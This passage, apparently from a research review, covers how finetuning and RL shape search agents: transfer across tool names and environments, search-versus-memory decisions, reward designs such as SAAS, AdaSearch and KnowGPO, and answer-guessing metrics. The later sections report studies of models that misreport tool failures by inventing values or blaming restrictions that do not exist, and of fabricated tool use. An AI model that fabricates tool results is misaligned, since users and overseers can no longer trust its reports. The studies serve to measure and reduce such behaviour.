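| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 → 30.5 | 7.0 → 10.5 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 → 46.0 | 25.0 → 31.5 | 27.0 → 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
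| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 → 55.0 | 49.0 → 44.0 | 45.0 → 36.0 |

Training improved all four models when the actions kept their original names. When symbols replaced those names, three of the four did clearly worse than before training, and both Qwen models also did worse with synonyms. The standard benchmark uses the original names, so it would have shown only the improvement. In failed runs, Gu and colleagues found agents repeatedly calling actions by their old names, just as the Sokoban models kept answering with the old names for the moves.

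The cause is probably the same too, because the action names never vary between training trajectories from one environment. The model has to read the retrieved text because it does vary. This would explain why searching unfamiliar documents hurts performance less than renaming a familiar command, even though the new name seems like a smaller change to a person.

The problem did not appear in BabyAI, a game set in a grid of rooms, where the finetuned Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 with the original names, 79.6 with synonyms and 84.2 with symbols. Gu and colleagues suggest that training gives the model a better understanding when it practises each tool more, for example through short trajectories that concentrate on one tool.

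### How far does the skill carry?

A new environment changes both the actions and the task. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B in five text-based environments. The Agent-FLAN finetuning dataset includes trajectories from ALFWorld, while the AgentRefine data comes from many invented environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
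|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

The model trained on Agent-FLAN did very well in the environment it had seen in training and poorly in the others. Even reordering the action descriptions in ALFWorld made it fail. Training on varied environments gave a lower score in ALFWorld but higher scores everywhere else. The model in the first row had general instruction tuning, but the other two versions started from the base model, which hadn't. The figures therefore don't prove that Agent-FLAN's trajectories damaged an existing ability.

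Moving from short answers to research reports changes the task but not the tools. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), four open-source search agents scored between 32.4 and 35.9 on a benchmark of long reports, while an agent trained on both short answers and reports scored 45.9. One of the four, WebSailor-32B, scored 43.7 for following instructions but only 22.7 for depth. The gap may reflect weaker agents overall rather than a failure to transfer, because the four are also much worse at short answers, scoring 3.8 to 11.1 on BrowseComp against 43.6 for the agent trained on both. Tongyi DeepResearch, which matches that agent on BrowseComp, nearly matches it on reports.

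Two papers claim wider transfer. Zhou and colleagues report that preference training raised their agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, from 11.7 to 13.8. They list no score for the original model, so we can't tell whether or how much the trajectories themselves helped. *Iris* reports that its search data also improved general tool use and office work, but gives no figures.

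| What differs from training | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Strong | Llama-2-7B gained 24 points on Bamboogle |
| The documents | Good, from one study | GPT-OSS-20B kept 1 to 13 points more of the needed documents in three other collections |
| The names of the tools | Poor | Both Qwen3 models did worse on ALFWorld than before training |
| The kind of task | Poor or unproven | Llama-2-7B gained nothing on MMLU and lost 7 points on StrategyQA |

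These grades apply to current training sets, and the third may be the easiest to improve. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) proposes pairing each training example with a copy that has uninformative tool names, so that only the descriptions identify the right tool. A similar change worked for the answer-only Sokoban models. Changing the labels in the training data won't necessarily help with tools that do something new, which are a harder case than familiar tools with new names.

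## Can finetuning teach a model when to search and when to rely on memory?

A model that has learned to search still needs stored knowledge to choose queries and evaluate results. It also has to decide whether it can answer correctly from memory, and whether to rely on a page or its memory when the two disagree. The magazine question from *ReAct* shows how both decisions can go wrong.

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
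|---|---|---|
| Needless search | The model knows both founding dates and looks them up anyway | Remove the search tool and see whether it still answers correctly |
| Missing search | It doesn't know the dates and answers without looking | Compare its answers with and without search |
| Trusting a wrong memory | The page gives 1844, but the model uses 1850 | Change the date on the page and see whether the answer follows |
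| Trusting a wrong page | The page misprints 1844 as 1994, and the model copies it | Put false dates on pages about facts the model knows |
| Inventing a result | The search fails, and the model reports a date as if it had found one | Make the tool return nothing usable |

No simple rule avoids all of these. A model that always follows retrieved text will never answer from outdated memory, but it will repeat every error in that text. The small models that Farahani and colleagues tested with false prompts behaved much like this, copying statements they could have corrected from memory.

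### Do search agents discover answers or confirm them?

Removing the search tool is the simplest way to find out how much of an agent's performance comes from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without tools on four benchmarks, and counted a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory. Scores would be lower with one attempt per question, but memory still contributes a good deal.

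Some models can answer more questions from memory than others. On 3,869 questions from search benchmarks, *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% without retrieval and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. The researchers therefore had Qwen write the final answers in their search experiments, so that the scores would depend more on the evidence found.

*LiveBrowseComp* also left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with search. The paper concludes that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses. However, the test counts it as a failure when an agent sensibly declines to answer because it found no support for its guess. Some of the remaining documents also looked relevant and could have misled the agents. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show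 whether the agents were misled or declined to answer.

Tracing the agents' queries gives more direct evidence. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. Early queries have to rely on that reasoning, but the share rose to over 60% later in the search, when the agents had plenty of documents to draw on. When the agents retrieved supporting evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

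To take memory out of the test, the researchers had people write 335 questions that depended on obscure events from the previous 90 days. All 11 models scored below 2% on these without tools. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People who could use only web search solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the new questions don't seem much harder to research. Memory therefore seems to account for a substantial part of BrowseComp scores, but the agents can also find facts they could not have memorised. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions.

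Web pages that leak benchmark answers can also inflate scores, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that checking for Hugging Face URLs misses some of these leaks.

### Copying a teacher that already knows the answer

Strong models' reliance on memory affects the trajectories that smaller models learn from. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports an average of 5.7 tool calls for Claude 4 Sonnet, 4.9 for GLM-4.6 and 18.1 for GPT-OSS-120B on the same questions. The paper explains that flagship models often use internal knowledge to narrow the candidates to very few at the first step, and then need only a little checking. A small model finetuned on such a trajectory would practise naming a candidate it has no way of knowing. The same mismatch teaches models to guess when they train on unfamiliar answers. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as their teacher partly for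 this reason.

They didn't train a second student on Claude's trajectories for comparison, but another of their experiments supports the concern. They gave a copy of their own 8-billion-parameter model key pieces of evidence for each question, which cut the average number of steps it needed from 17.7 to 3.5. They then trained the ordinary model, without the evidence, to match the informed copy's predictions. After 50 training steps, it took 30.9 turns per question on a subset of BrowseComp and scored 11.8%, compared with 36.1 turns and 12.8% after the same amount of ordinary RL. The difference in scores is small, but the model had clearly learned to search less without gaining any knowledge.

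### When a tool and memory disagree

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models each question twice, once telling them to use only memory and once telling them to use only tools. They discarded responses that didn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the two answers differed, and which answer was right.

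| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool answer right | Only the memory answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

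The paper gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its own table average 39.9%. The variation matters more than the average. When GPT-4o's answers from memory and from the tool differ, the tool's answer is more likely to be right. When the Groq model's answers differ, the one from memory is right about thirty times as often as the one from the tool. Across all questions, including those where the two answers agreed, the Groq model was right 48.8% of the time from memory and 11.9% with tools.

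Calculators and databases are rarely that unreliable, so most of these conflicts must come from how the model used the tool. It had to choose a tool, write the request and interpret the result. A model that makes many mistakes at these steps should not rely on the result.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to resolve the conflicts by warning models about misinformation, rephrasing the questions and adding retrieved documents, but none worked well. Most of their questions came from mathematics problems and exams, so the rates don't measure how often a web page contradicts a model's memory.

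### Why ordinary RL leads to needless searches

An agent rewarded only for correct answers has little reason to skip a search, because searching often helps and is not penalised. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory.

In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers had almost stopped answering without searching by step 50 of training. Later, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

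The obvious remedy, subtracting a small amount from the reward for each search, worked badly in both studies. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model became less accurate than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. When Lin and colleagues deducted 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.2%, compared with 38.1% without the penalty.

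The RL algorithm they used suggests one reason. After subtracting the average reward for the question, it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at an easy question are all correct and use 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. With a penalty of λ per search, the rewards are 1, 1 − λ, 1 − λ and 1 − 2λ. The average is 1 − λ and the standard deviation is λ/√2, so the training signals are

$$+\sqrt{2},\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad -\sqrt{2}$$

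whatever the value of λ. If two of the four attempts had been right and two wrong, with no penalty, the signals would have been +1 and −1. Even a tiny penalty can therefore push the model harder towards skipping searches on easy questions than a correct answer pushes it on difficult ones. The habit could then spread to questions that do need a search.

### Penalising only the searches that weren't needed

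Tang and colleagues avoid the flat penalty by checking, during training, which questions the model can currently answer without searching. The model attempts each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. If at least two attempts without search are correct, the question counts as answerable from memory. If none of those is correct but some attempts with search are, it counts as needing search. Any other question counts as unclear.

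The reward for an attempt is then

$$R = F_1 - \alpha E$$

F<sub>1</sub> measures how well the words of the answer match the reference, from 0 to 1, α is the penalty per excess search, and E is the number of excess searches. If memory is enough to answer the question, every search is excess. If the question needs a search, E counts only the searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. E is zero for unclear questions and for answers that aren't fully correct.

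With α = 0.1 (an invented value), a correct attempt at a question the model can answer from memory earns a reward of 1 with no searches and 0.8 with two. On a question where every correct attempt needed at least two searches, a correct attempt earns 1 with two searches and 0.8 with four. Two searches therefore reduce the reward by 0.2 on the first question but not on the second.

Tang and colleagues applied the penalty only after accuracy had stopped improving, so that the model would learn to search before it learned to limit its searches. They compared their method with others on seven question sets.

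| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | Searches per question | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no search tool | 23.1 | – | 29.1 | – |
| SFT on successful trajectories | 40.6 | 1.63 | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| *Search-R1* | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG, RL that also scores single steps | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

The 7-billion-parameter SAAS model was 1.1 points less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. Both safeguards improved accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when searches were penalised from the start, and to 42.8% when the questions were sorted only once, before training. The share of questions a model can answer from memory changes as it trains, and in an earlier run it rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

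The model's 7-billion-parameter version still searched unnecessarily on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory. SFT on successful trajectories did nearly as well, at 52.5%, while *Search-R1* was at 82.8% and HiPRAG at 100%. So the tendency to search for everything comes more from the RL rewards than from training on trajectories.

The study doesn't measure how often models skip searches they need, but there are signs that this happens. On Natural Questions, SAAS made at most about half as many searches as HiPRAG and scored 8 to 9 points lower at both model sizes.

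### Asking first whether the model knows

Lin and colleagues make the decision to search a separate step. They first train a model with RL to answer questions both from memory and with search. Then they sample several answers from memory to each training question and label the question "yes" if at least half are right and "no" otherwise. A second round of RL rewards the model for reasoning about whether it can answer from memory and predicting the label. In use, the model makes this prediction first and searches only if it predicts "no".

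| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers | No search, out of questions it could answer from memory | Correct, out of questions it answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* | 40.7 | 1.1 | 47.3 |
| RL with a flat penalty per search | 36.2 | 79.0 | 41.4 |
| AdaSearch, with SFT on the labels | 36.6 | 69.4 | 46.6 |
| AdaSearch, with RL on the labels | 39.0 | 71.4 | 53.0 |

AdaSearch cut unnecessary searching by 34% to 38% compared with *Search-R1*, and its accuracy was only about two points lower. But when the Llama model answered from memory, it was wrong almost half the time. Overall accuracy hardly suffered, probably because the model would have got many of those questions wrong with search as well. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right but worded differently, since the test required an exact match.

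SFT can partly teach a model when to search and when to rely on memory. The SFT version learned to output the label without reasoning first. With Qwen, it gave slightly more correct answers than the RL version (37.0% against 36.0%) but was worse at deciding when to search. With Llama, it gave fewer correct answers and was also worse at deciding when to search.

R1-Searcher++, the successor to *R1-Searcher*, also tries to move facts from search results into memory. It favours correct answers that use fewer searches. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), it also rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, in effect turning search trajectories into reasoning traces. It then trains the model on these traces so that the model has less to look up later.

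Large agents can have the opposite problem of searching too little. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that its model fell behind on open-ended research tasks because it tended to rely on memory instead of searching widely.

### Rewarding the searches that find something

Penalties discourage unnecessary searches but don't show a model which searches are useful. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each training question into the separate facts needed to answer it. After every search, another model checks which of these facts the results establish for the first time, and the search earns one point for each such fact.

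The method then compares searches made from the same state of knowledge. Suppose two attempts at the magazine question have both found that Arthur's Magazine began in 1844. One now looks up First for Women and finds 1989, which earns a point. The other repeats its first search and earns nothing. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the useful search gets a signal of +1 and the repeated one −1. The signal used for training is

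$$A = (1-\omega)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \omega\,A_{\text{search}}$$

where A<sub>answer</sub> compares the final answers of all the attempts, and ω sets the balance. If the attempt with the useful search later fails and gets an answer signal of −1, then with ω = 0.5 the two cancel out. Ordinary RL would have penalised the useful search along with the rest of the failed attempt.

With Qwen3-8B, this raised the score on BrowseComp-ZH to 38.8%, compared with 32.9% for RL on final answers alone, and on GAIA to 40.2%, compared with 35.0%. The reward makes searching more productive, but it doesn't teach a model to rely on memory. The model gets no reward for a fact it already knows until a search result confirms it, so it is rewarded more for looking the fact up than for recalling it.

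### Results that the tool never returned

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when neither memory nor the tool can supply an answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from invented company systems, such as an account balance, and forced it to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave a value anyway or blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

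How honestly the model reported a tool failure depended almost entirely on whether the tool returned an error message. When it did, the model always reported the problem. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model misreported the result in 45.3% of cases. Some of these responses only repeated the unusable text as if it were the answer, which is less misleading than making up a balance. When the tool returned an empty result, which is the closest match to a search that finds nothing, the model misreported it in 8.1% of cases.

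The overall rate fell to 0.87% when one sentence added to the prompt told the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. The model could evidently recognise most of these failures but didn't check for them unless told to.

Sometimes the tool doesn't run at all. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studied 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. In almost all of the cases it examined from proprietary models, the model had written a tool command and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the task before the command could run, so the rates reflect the software as well as the models. Qwen2.5-14B made real tool calls in 61% of its attempts with this software and in 93.5% with its standard tool-calling interface.

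*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often. In one of its tests, a model is told to use a tool that isn't available and is given only an unsuitable one. The scoring counts any direct answer as a hallucination, even a correct one from memory.

### Admitting ignorance

If memory and search both fail, the model should say that it doesn't know. The RL methods above don't teach this because they reward a refusal no more than a wrong answer, and Kang and colleagues found that such rewards lead a model to guess. If a correct answer instead earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half. Finetuning on "I don't know" labels can also teach models to decline, but they then give fewer correct answers.

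The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) uses this same scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals, not the share of all answers that are wrong. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 70 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 15 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 45 has a rate of 25%, although it gives just as many wrong answers.

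In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, still gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newer model was no less accurate.

These figures don't show that finetuning data caused the difference. The two models may also differ in their pretraining, their RL rewards and the instructions they receive, and any of these could change how readily they guess. The rate also covers different questions for each model, because it includes only those the model failed to answer correctly.
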